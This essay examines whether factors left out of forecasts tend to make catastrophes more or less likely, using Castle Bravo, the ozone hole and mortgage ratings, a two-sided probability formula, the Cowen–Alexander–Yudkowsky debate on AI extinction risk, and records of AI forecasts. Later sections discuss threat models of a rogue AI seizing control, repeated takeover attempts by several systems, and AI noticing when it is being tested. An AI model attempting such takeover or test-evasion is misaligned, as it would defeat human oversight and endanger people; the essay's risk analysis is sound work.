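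Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon* reports that planners placed the ships and drew the exclusion zone for a yield of five megatons. The bomb was three times as powerful. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its energy, so tripling the yield extends that distance by about 44%. Fallout, which did most of the harm, grows roughly in proportion to the energy from fission. It spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese trawler, one of whom died. The outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

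The usual explanation is that the designers left a dangerous reaction out of their model. The bomb's fuel combined deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with lithium that was 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which then fuses with the deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers expected the lithium-7 to do nothing. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, which can make still more tritium from lithium-6. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives this explanation, as does *Probing the Improbable*, which uses it as an example of scientists who understood the theory but built too narrow a model.

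Bates and Chadwick, both at Los Alamos, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). They confirm that nobody had studied the lithium-7 reaction in detail before the test, and that physicists' estimate of how readily it happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when they ran the bomb through the laboratory's modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the original calculations may have gone wrong in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but they say the real reason may never be fully understood.

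Bravo remains a striking example of experts misjudging a danger by a factor of two or more, with lives at stake and good physics to work from, but it is no longer a good example of a factor left out of the model. If the pressure equations were at fault, the designers had included the right factor and given it the wrong value. Yet the story that they had overlooked a lithium reaction circulated for decades, in popular histories and in the laboratory's own documents. People seem to find it natural to explain a failed forecast by one thing the experts forgot, which is a reason for caution when critics explain failed forecasts of doom the same way.

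### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, threatened it. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything, but their stability also lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them up there and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions leave it unchanged.

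The US National Research Council then published a series of estimates of how much ozone would eventually disappear if people kept releasing CFCs.

| Estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| Rowland and Molina, mid-1970s | 7–13%, within a century |
| National Research Council, 1976 | 7.5% |
| National Research Council, 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years |
| National Research Council, 1982 | 5–9% |
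| National Research Council, 1984 | 2–4% |

The first row comes from Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), which also reports that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase. The estimates changed so much mainly because chemists kept remeasuring the rates of known reactions. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the 1979 panel had doubled the earlier estimate and that a British government report said scientists understood too little for such numbers to mean much. Each revision changed the estimate by a factor of two or more, which was a reason to agree with the British. But no one could tell from the revisions which way the next surprise would go, and by 1984 a reader could easily have concluded that the danger was fading as the science improved.

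In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in Nature that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in the southern spring. NASA's satellite pictures confirmed the hole that August. The 1984 estimate is not directly comparable with this measurement, because it was a worldwide average for the distant future and the measurement covered one region in one season. But by the early 1990s worldwide ozone was about 5% below its earlier level, already a larger loss than the 1984 estimate.

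The official models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. They treated ozone chemistry as reactions between gases, which leave most of the chlorine in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. During the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere grows cold enough for thin clouds of frozen particles to form. The two compounds react on these particles and release chlorine gas, which builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks. The hole has appeared each year since 1982, from August to November, according to *A Hole in the Sky*.

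Meteorologists knew that the clouds existed, but the modellers had no reason to think they mattered for ozone. The modellers' list of threats had been growing. *Model Predictions*, a chapter of an official review from the mid-1980s, names high-flying aircraft, CFCs, related gases and nitrogen fertiliser as the dangers covered in earlier assessments. Adding more pollutants could not have revealed the hole, because CFCs were already on the list and the models lacked a later step in what happened to the chlorine from CFCs. Of the four cases, this is the clearest in which an unlisted factor made things worse. It also vindicated people who had thought CFCs dangerous, although none of them had predicted the hole.

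Governments responded quickly, while scientists were still establishing the cause. In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, they had signed a convention in Vienna that promised research but set no limits on CFCs. The first papers linking the hole to the polar clouds appeared only in June 1986, and that September DuPont, the largest manufacturer, supported worldwide limits. A year later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments banned nearly all production. The amount of chlorine in the stratosphere has been falling slowly since the 1990s, and atmospheric scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 state in the second half of this century.

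### Mortgage securities

Before 2008, American banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them and sold investors claims on the repayments, divided into layers called tranches. When borrowers stopped paying, the lowest tranche took the losses first, and the top tranche lost money only after the ones below it were wiped out. Credit rating agencies graded each tranche by how likely it was to fail, from AAA for the safest down through AA, A and BBB.

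*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) compares the failure rates that the rating agency Standard & Poor's assumed in its software in June 2006 with what happened to securities issued from 2005 to 2007 and backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers).

| Rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share in default by July 2009 | Ratio |
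|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

The AAA tranches mostly kept paying, though many lost their top rating. The worst losses came from a second round of packaging. Banks bought BBB tranches from many pools, combined them into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and divided these into tranches too. Rating agencies gave most of each CDO an AAA rating, even though it consisted of claims rated only BBB.

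This could be sound if the BBB tranches failed for unrelated reasons. Suppose a bank combines 100 tranches, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top claim loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 4% chance that house prices fall across the whole country. If they do, each tranche has a 60% chance of default, and if they don't, each has a 2.7% chance. The overall chance for each tranche is still 5%, but the chance that more than 20 fail is now about 4%, roughly two million times as high.

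The agencies did assume some correlation between securities. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always failing together, Standard & Poor's used 0.3 for securities of the same type. MacKenzie found that this seemed cautious at the time, since an estimate from mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 was only 0.06. But house prices rose throughout those years, so the data held almost no evidence of what a national fall would do. Around 2006 a few specialists at one agency worked out the correlation from the underlying mortgages, partly out of curiosity, and got about 0.8. They never wrote it up, because they weren't responsible for rating these securities and knew that their method was crude. One of MacKenzie's interviewees told him that an assumption of 0.5 would have been enough to make CDOs built from BBB tranches unprofitable.

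House prices rose by about 50% and then fell by 30%, according to *Subprime Mortgages and the Housing Bubble* by Brueckner, Calem and Nakamura. Banks issued CDOs backed by mortgage securities and similar assets, and more than 80% of those issued in 2007 were in default by 2009. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses on this class of security at $290 billion, out of $1.4 trillion for the whole crisis.

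Econlib (2013) describes a 2005 report in which analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated losses on subprime loans under several paths for house prices. The three most favourable paths led to losses of between 1% and 6%. The worst, labelled "meltdown", had prices falling by 5% a year and led to losses of 17.1%. The analysts gave it a 5% chance. They had therefore considered the danger, but even their worst path was too mild, because three years of it would have lowered house prices by only about 14%.

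Economists disagree about why so many people gave so little weight to a fall in house prices. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, blame an honest but mistaken belief that prices would keep rising. They point out that the banks that built the securities kept many of them and nearly went under, which is hard to explain if the banks knew prices would fall. Löffler (2009) argues that ordinary risk models could have allowed for a crash, and that risk managers either failed to apply them or were overruled by their superiors. Other evidence suggests that the rating agencies wanted to please the banks that paid them. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's adjustments to its own model and found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDO notes it rated AAA met only its standard for AA. MacKenzie accepts that standards probably slipped, but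 thinks the slippage in mortgage ratings was small compared with default rates up to 300 times higher than assumed.

On any of these accounts, the forecasters had identified the danger and should have given it more weight. Holding back probability for unidentified dangers would have helped a little, by accident, and only if it allowed for a cause that could hit every tranche at once. Allowing only for unrelated surprises would have left the top ratings almost unchanged.

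### Omissions in both directions

The ozone hole is enough to show that factors missing from a forecast are not always helpful. Fission supports the same conclusion, since Rutherford could not have listed it in 1933 and within twelve years it led to weapons that killed well over 100,000 people. The other evidence is less clear. The mortgage analysts underrated a danger they had named, much as Ehrlich underrated seeds he had named, and nobody knows what went wrong with the calculations for Bravo. Forecasters of safety and forecasters of doom both seem to have often misjudged the strength of factors they had already listed.

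The four cases, too, are famous because the experts were wrong, so they cannot show how often omissions make things worse. Many forecasts of safety hold up. In the 1940s, for example, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculations in 1946 and concluded that it could not, and none of the hundreds of atmospheric tests since then has done so.

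None of the four cases involved human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The harm was serious, but people found out what had gone wrong and in two cases wrote a treaty. The cases show that an omission can make a danger several times worse than experts expected. They are much weaker evidence on whether an omission could turn an otherwise safe world into one that ends in catastrophe.

A complete set of forecasts, including the ones that went well, would be better evidence, and the Castle series is a small example of one. The United States exploded six bombs in the Pacific that spring. Bravo, Romeo, Union and Yankee all exceeded their predicted yields by more than half. Nectar came close to its prediction, and Koon, designed by the Livermore laboratory, produced about a tenth of the megaton its designers expected. The errors ran in both directions, with more on the dangerous side. But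 the four bombs that exceeded their predictions came from one laboratory, whose designers used similar methods, and a single flaw in those methods could account for all four.

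## Giving unforeseen dangers the same treatment as unforeseen rescues

A forecaster who holds back probability only for unlisted factors that could prevent catastrophe can never raise her estimate by doing so. The ozone hole and nuclear fission show that unlisted factors can also make things worse, so she needs a second number for those. Adding it is simple, but its effect depends heavily on her initial estimate.

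### The two-sided formula

Let p be the estimated probability of catastrophe from the listed routes, after allowing for any listed blockers. Let r be the chance that an unlisted blocker stops a catastrophe those routes would have caused, and s the chance that an unlisted accelerant causes a catastrophe when those routes would not have.

Catastrophe can then come about in two ways. The listed routes may lead to it with no unlisted blocker to stop them, which has probability p(1 − r). Or the listed routes may come to nothing and an accelerant may cause a catastrophe anyway, which has probability (1 − p)s. The corrected estimate, p′, is the sum:

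p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s

Suppose r and s are both 20%. A forecaster who starts at 95% keeps four-fifths of that, or 76%, and adds a fifth of the remaining 5%, or 1%, so she ends at 77%. One who starts at 50% loses ten points and gains ten, so she stays at 50%. One who starts at 5% keeps 4% and adds a fifth of the remaining 95%, or 19%, so she ends at 23%.

| Unlisted blocker (r) | Unlisted accelerant (s) | 95% becomes | 50% becomes | 5% becomes |
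|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 76% | 40% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| 20% | 5% | 76% | 43% | 9% |
| 5% | 20% | 91% | 58% | 24% |

Equal chances of an unforeseen rescue and an unforeseen danger leave an estimate of catastrophe unchanged only if it is 50%. A rescue changes the outcome only if the listed routes would have led to catastrophe, and a danger changes it only if they wouldn't have. At 95%, a rescue is therefore much more likely than a danger to change the outcome, so the estimate falls, while an estimate of 5% rises for the same reason.

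Critics who ignore accelerants when they attack a 95% estimate are therefore making a small mistake, since including accelerants changes the answer from 76% to 77%. They make a much larger mistake when they apply the same one-sided reserve to their own low estimate. A reserve for blockers alone lowers 5% to 4%, but equal treatment raises it to 23%. A critic with a 5% estimate who thinks people who predict catastrophe should be humbler about what they have left out may therefore have to raise her own estimate more than fourfold.

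The correction leaves an estimate unchanged where the loss to blockers, p × r, equals the gain from accelerants, (1 − p) × s. That happens when p = s/(r + s). Every other estimate moves towards this point, and the formula can be rewritten to show how far:

p′ = s/(r + s) + (1 − r − s) × (p − s/(r + s))

The correction moves the estimate toward the point by a fraction r + s of the distance between them, where r + s can't exceed 100%. With r and s both at 20%, the point is 50%. An estimate of 95% is 45 points away, and removing 40% of that distance leaves 27 points, which gives 77%. With r at 20% and s at 5%, the point is 20%, so an estimate of 5% nearly doubles even though blockers are four times as likely as accelerants. With r at 5% and s at 20%, the point is 80%, and an estimate of 95% falls to 91%.

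In the example of the five routes, a 15% reserve for an unlisted blocker lowered the estimate from 74% to 63%. Adding 15% for an unlisted accelerant raises it to 67%. Splitting a single 15% reserve equally between the two gives 70%. However, some listed blockers would stop accelerants too. For example, if AI progress halts for good, no AI system can cause a catastrophe by a route that nobody thought of. If every listed blocker would stop accelerants, an accelerant can make a difference only in the 6% of cases where no listed blocker occurs and the routes still don't lead to catastrophe. The estimate with both 15% allowances is then 64%.

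### The dispute is about the fallback

The two-sided formula is a version of the formula Ord and colleagues gave for an argument that may be flawed. Take "flawed" to mean only that an unlisted factor decides the outcome, and set

P(¬A) = r + s

fallback probability = s/(r + s)

The formula then gives

(1 − r − s) × p + (r + s) × s/(r + s) = p − rp − sp + s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s

which is the two-sided correction. So the point towards which every estimate moves is the fallback probability. Two people can agree entirely about how likely forecasters are to have missed something decisive and still correct the same estimate in opposite directions, because they disagree about what would happen if the forecasters had.

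The next table shows the effect of three fallbacks, assuming a 20% chance that something unlisted decides the outcome. That is the highest figure that seemed defensible based on the famine forecasts.

| Fallback probability | 95% becomes | 50% becomes | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 41% | 5% |
| 50% | 86% | 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 94% | 58% | 22% |

A pessimist with an estimate of 95% and a fallback of 90% can admit a one-in-five chance of a decisive omission and lower her estimate by only one point. An optimist whose estimate and fallback are both 5% can admit the same chance without changing her estimate at all. Admitting that she might have missed something changes a forecaster's estimate little if her fallback is close to it, so the people on each side who sound humblest may have changed their estimates the least.

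### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) makes one of the best-known arguments that uncertainty about AI should make people worry less. It first appeared that March on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. Cowen thinks that most Americans alive today have never lived through truly radical technological change and that AI will bring it. He argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the long-term results of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely. On this view, extinction is a distant possibility, like any other future someone might imagine.

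Cowen's agnosticism doesn't establish his conclusion. If nobody can predict what AI will do, the chance that a forecaster's argument is flawed is close to 100%, so the estimate should be close to the fallback. To get a low fallback, Cowen needs the further claim that extinction is one specific scenario among many. If there are a hundred possible futures at 1% each, and 30 of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 30% even though every scenario is unlikely. People who expect catastrophe usually think of it as this kind of broad category. They argue that once AI systems make most of the important decisions, most of the ways events could go are bad for humans.

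Cowen's better argument is that destroying is easier than creating, so people can easily tell a story that ends in destruction but find it harder and harder to see how a future society would hold together. The longer they argue about AI, the more pessimistic they become, whatever the truth. If he is right, forecasters' lists contain most of the dangers and few of the rescues, so most of the unlisted factors are rescues. That would justify making r much larger than s, and it is the best defence of the critics' habit of holding back probability for blockers alone.

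The famine forecasts give this defence only limited support, because Ehrlich had listed the remedy that worked. He may have underrated it because of a bias towards stories of destruction, but that would be a reason to give more weight to listed factors that could prevent a catastrophe, rather than to hold back more probability for unlisted ones.

Cowen also anticipates an objection: would you step into a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land safely? He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the calm period is ending anyway and AI at least offers large benefits, including help with other existential risks. This may be a good reason to go ahead with AI, but it doesn't make an AI catastrophe less likely. Two months later, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) announced an interview in which he argued that people who worry about AI need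 to make a more convincing case. That puts the burden of proof on them, which amounts to starting from a low probability of catastrophe and asking for evidence to raise it.

The longest record behind such a low number is human survival. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule turns that into a 1 in 3,002 chance of extinction in the next century, or about 0.03%. This is useful evidence about volcanoes, asteroids and other natural dangers, which were much the same in most of those centuries, but none of those centuries contained AI systems more capable than people. As a fallback for AI, 0.03% is correct only if such systems add nothing to the danger, which is the question at issue.

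### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander named this argument in his reply to Cowen, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. In his version, someone says that the situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, so it will be fine.

He asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, but nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. The aliens might want to share their technology, study humans, convert them to a religion, or buy uranium and leave. The ship might be empty. Someone could list a hundred such stories, only one of which has the aliens killing everybody, and put the danger at 1%. Someone who invented more harmless stories could get it below 0.5%. This is the splitting error from the disjunctive forecasts, applied in the opposite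 direction.

Alexander does the same with base rates. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, but he says that about a dozen times a sapient species has given rise to a more intelligent successor that wiped it out. Laplace's rule gives a 1% chance of extinction based on the inventions and 93% based on the successors. The count of successors is shaky, because *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived alongside each other in East Africa for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody knows whether the later species killed off the earlier one. Alexander offers that count mainly to show that Cowen hasn't explained why a low base rate is the right one.

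He also rejects the idea that a danger should be given zero probability until someone proves it is real. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, he recalls, doctors told worried people that there was no evidence it could spread between humans. There was no evidence that it couldn't, either, because nobody had studied the question. People took the lack of evidence as reassurance, so they opposed precautions that they turned out to need.

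Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a question, such as "are bloxors greeblic?", should answer 50%, and that anyone who gives another number, including zero, should present their reasons. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is 33%, which he says took a lot of thought. He complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%.

The 50% rule works for bloxors because nobody knows what the words mean. For AI, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, and total ignorance gives no reason to prefer one division over another. Exactly one of these three claims about the next few centuries is true: AI kills everyone, AI permanently takes control but leaves people alive, or neither happens. They therefore can't all have a 50% chance. Giving each a third makes catastrophe 67% likely. Dividing the last claim into ten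 kinds of happy future, and again giving every claim an equal chance, makes it 17% likely.

Setting r equal to s also leads to a fallback of 50%, but for a different reason: it assumes that unlisted factors would cause a catastrophe as often as they would prevent one. That assumption needs evidence as much as any other claim about the world. Treating unforeseen dangers and unforeseen rescues alike means holding both to the same standard of evidence, which can produce different numbers for each.

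One way to do that is to use Laplace's rule twice. For r, we can use the 20% it gave for the three dated famine forecasts. None of the four failed reassurances (about chain reactions, the Bravo test, the ozone layer and mortgages) ended in human extinction or a permanent loss of control, so s is one in six, or about 17%. The fallback is then 45%. But both chances are this high only because there are so few cases. Using the hundred inventions instead lowers s to 1% and the fallback to about 5%.

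An unlisted blocker has to close every listed route to catastrophe, while an unlisted accelerant only has to open one new route, so accelerants should be easier to find. But most unpleasant surprises would not count as accelerants, because a new pathogen, a financial crash or a runaway computer virus could do terrible harm without coming close to ending humanity.

### Rockets and second chances

Yudkowsky has argued that surprises will mostly make things worse. In a podcast interview in early 2023, he granted that he was certainly wrong about something. But he said that while engineers building a rocket for the first time can be expected to get something wrong, it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. In the formula, errors about a hard engineering task make s much larger than r, so the fallback is close to 100% and admitting error does not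 lower a high estimate.

Some pessimists add that being unable to predict AI is itself a danger. To make a system safe, its developers need to know, for example, when it will become able to recognise that they are testing it. If they can't predict that, they are less likely to have the right safeguard ready. These pessimists also point out that doubting one's own model of the risk is reassuring only if what one would believe without that model is reassuring.

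*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) is the fullest statement of the engineering argument. The essay, posted on the forum LessWrong on 4 May 2026, is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its three main examples are projects whose planners expected trouble, prepared for it and failed anyway.

NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio, so engineers could correct mistakes after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not correct the error.

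NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines during the 11-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier missions to learn from, could test parts in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

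France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts built from 1929 onwards, left a gap at the Ardennes forest. French commanders estimated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans came through in May 1940, and France fell before its generals could use what they had learned.

Yudkowsky concludes that humanity gets one real attempt at superintelligence. Researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, and he says he never claimed otherwise. But they can safely experiment only on systems that couldn't kill everyone, and the lessons then have to hold for systems that could. Many ideas that work under easy conditions fail under harder ones, and he compares the problem to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

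Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay replied that few of his opponents deny this. Several of those opponents had written that there will be a first critical attempt and that earlier experiments can improve its chances. The disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems will still be true of strong ones, and the examples can't be used to estimate that. One commenter compared the essay's argument to answering the question of whether this month's painting sales will cover the rent by saying that selling paintings brings in money.

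Yudkowsky's examples are also all failures, chosen to illustrate a kind of failure. Roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed, which is a bad record for such careful engineers but far from 100%. Viking 1 itself worked on the surface for more than six years before it failed, although NASA had planned for 90 days. It lasted so long because engineers who expect unpleasant surprises build in a margin, and some of the surprises never come. Yudkowsky answers that NASA understood its probes far better than AI companies understand their systems, and that good engineers attempt only what they already have strong reasons to think possible. He says that no aerospace engineer would agree to build a contagious virus that stops people ageing, however careful the testing. If making a superintelligence safe is like that, the record of Mars missions makes success look much more likely than it is.

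### Replies to the rocket argument

A simple reply is that Yudkowsky is closer to an outside critic with a list of reasons why the rocket will crash than to the engineer in his own analogy. A mistake in the engineer's reasons for thinking the rocket will fly makes a crash more likely, while a mistake in the critic's reasons makes a crash less likely.

Probability theory supports this reply. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that catastrophe and survival are equally likely, then accepts three independent arguments that each triple the odds of catastrophe. The odds rise from even to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If she then finds that one argument is worthless, they fall to 9 to 1, or 90%. As long as her arguments favor catastrophe, finding mistakes in them should on average lower her estimate.

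There is one exception. Suppose she had started by giving humanity a one-in-a-million chance of survival, and her arguments had raised that to one in ten thousand. A mistake in her arguments would then make things look worse, because the fallback probability of doom would be even higher than her estimate. This position is consistent, but it means the rocket argument works only for someone who already expects doom before looking at the details, so it can't be her reason for expecting it.

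The remark makes more sense as a warning to optimists. If they have a plan for making AI safe and reasons to think it will work, they should worry about mistakes in those reasons. Read that way, the remark agrees with the two-sided formula, which lowers the estimated probability of doom when forecasters are confident of doom and raises it when they are confident of safety.

People who judge a project before it starts can also be too pessimistic because they foresee problems more easily than solutions. They may notice that the heat of re-entry would destroy a spacecraft but fail to imagine the heat-resistant tiles that will protect it. Defenders of the rocket argument answer that someone still has to invent the tiles, and engineers rarely solve a hard problem by accident. Edison's lamps used carbon filaments, for example, and others worked for decades before tungsten replaced them. Both points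 seem right. Outsiders often miss solutions, which is a reason to lower an outsider's estimate of catastrophe, but the solutions come only if people spend time and money looking for them.

AI also probably doesn't behave much like a rocket. Doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks and changing nothing else would destroy it, while doubling the size of a neural network usually works and often improves it. Yudkowsky once assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method of training AI to produce images, could not have worked on the first try. Ian Goodfellow, who invented them, says they worked within a day. But Goodfellow made an AI system more capable, while Yudkowsky worries about how hard it is to get such systems to do what people want. Unexpectedly easy gains in capability could leave people with less time than they need to solve that problem.

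### Which hard task the surprises would disrupt

The rocket argument rests on the sound general idea that surprises tend to spoil outcomes that need many things to go right. If success needs ten parts to work, one unexpected failure prevents it. Whether surprises favour safety or catastrophe therefore depends on which needs more things to go right. A surprise can ruin a plan or rescue it. In the fall of France, for example, the speed of the German advance ruined the French plan and rescued the German one.

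Yudkowsky thinks safety requires everything to work. Cowen's remark that destroying is easier than creating supports him, although Cowen used it against pessimists. If the remark is true of the world as well as of stories, an unforeseen disturbance is more likely to wreck a complicated society than to save one from disaster. Carlsmith's six conditions, by contrast, make catastrophe the outcome that requires many things to happen. For instance, someone has to build a sufficiently powerful system, and it has to seek power and overcome people's resistance. A surprise at any stage could prevent the catastrophe.

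The second picture is persuasive for a rogue AI that plans to seize control. The AI would face much the same difficulties as the engineers of the Mars Observer. It couldn't rehearse a real takeover, it would be acting in conditions it had never met, and if it failed, people might shut it down for good. A pessimist can answer that it could wait until it was sure of winning, and that there may be many such systems, each with its own chance. If 20 systems make an attempt and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. But that assumes people learn nothing from up to 19 failed attempts. If they halve the chance of success after each failure, the total is just under 10%. So this argument also depends on how much people can learn from failures they survive, the question that divided Yudkowsky and his readers.

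Other routes to catastrophe don't depend on a single plan that a surprise could spoil. For example, competing companies and governments could hand over decisions to AI systems bit by bit until people can't take them back, without anyone having to succeed at anything difficult. A terrorist attack with a pathogen is an intermediate case. The group may fail to make an effective pathogen for many unforeseen reasons, but once a good one is spreading, nothing further has to go right for the group.

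Building very powerful AI is also a hard task, and there the rocket argument favours safety, because unforeseen obstacles would at least delay catastrophe. A forecaster can multiply the chance that such AI gets built by the chance that catastrophe follows. Suppose that, if something unlisted proves decisive, there is an 80% chance that someone still builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. The fallback is then 48% if the chance of catastrophe from that AI is 60%, and 12% if it is 15%.

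These inputs are guesses, but the reasons behind them rule out the extremes fairly well. Setting the fallback at 1% or less means treating AI as one more invention and ignoring that it might act against people's wishes. A fallback above 90% is justified only if almost no surprise could delay powerful AI, stop a takeover or make a safety method work better than expected. A fallback between 10% and 60% seems defensible.

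That range matters less than the intensity of the debate suggests, at least for high estimates. With a 20% chance that something unlisted decides the outcome, the example's 74% becomes 61% at the low end of the range and 71% at the high end, so even a fairly pessimistic fallback lowers it a little. An estimate of 5% becomes 6% at the low end and more than triples to 16% at the high end, so optimists have more reason than pessimists to work out their fallback.

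## Which way surprises about AI have gone

Famine and the ozone layer are distant comparisons for AI. People have also made forecasts with specific dates about AI itself, and enough of those dates have passed to show whether AI has usually progressed faster or slower than they expected, and in some cases what they overlooked.

### Faster than forecast

In a 2022 tournament, 169 people estimated long-term risks to humanity and made shorter-term predictions that anyone could check. Some were experts on the risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions.

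One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on three benchmarks, or standard tests, of competition mathematics, general exam questions and reading long passages. On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%.

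A general distrust of new technology can't explain the four underestimates of AI progress, because the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Still, the four AI misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, since the same wave of better language models raised all the scores.

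*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and one result fell in the "far right tail" of their predictions, a score they had thought very unlikely. The experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

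In late 2025, a panel of experts predicted the best score an AI system would get on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon had a score of 33%, five years early. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so the apparent five years of progress amounts to a few more problems solved.

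METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, provides a longer series. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Extending the trend would put the horizon at about 145 minutes by November, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month. METR later corrected a modelling error that had raised recent figures by up to 20%, but most of the gap remains.

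The same update put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. METR changed its tasks between the two reports, adding many long ones, which explains part of the difference. On the old tasks the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which is about tenfold growth a year, so most of the acceleration appears on those tasks too.

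Even forecasters who knew this trend well have guessed too low. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. It may never be possible to check that guess, because the 12-hour estimate already had a range of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models can already do most of them.

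### Slower than forecast

People who expected rapid progress from the start have a more mixed record. Half of the 421 people who answered a forecasting survey around the beginning of 2025 thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the group's median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion.

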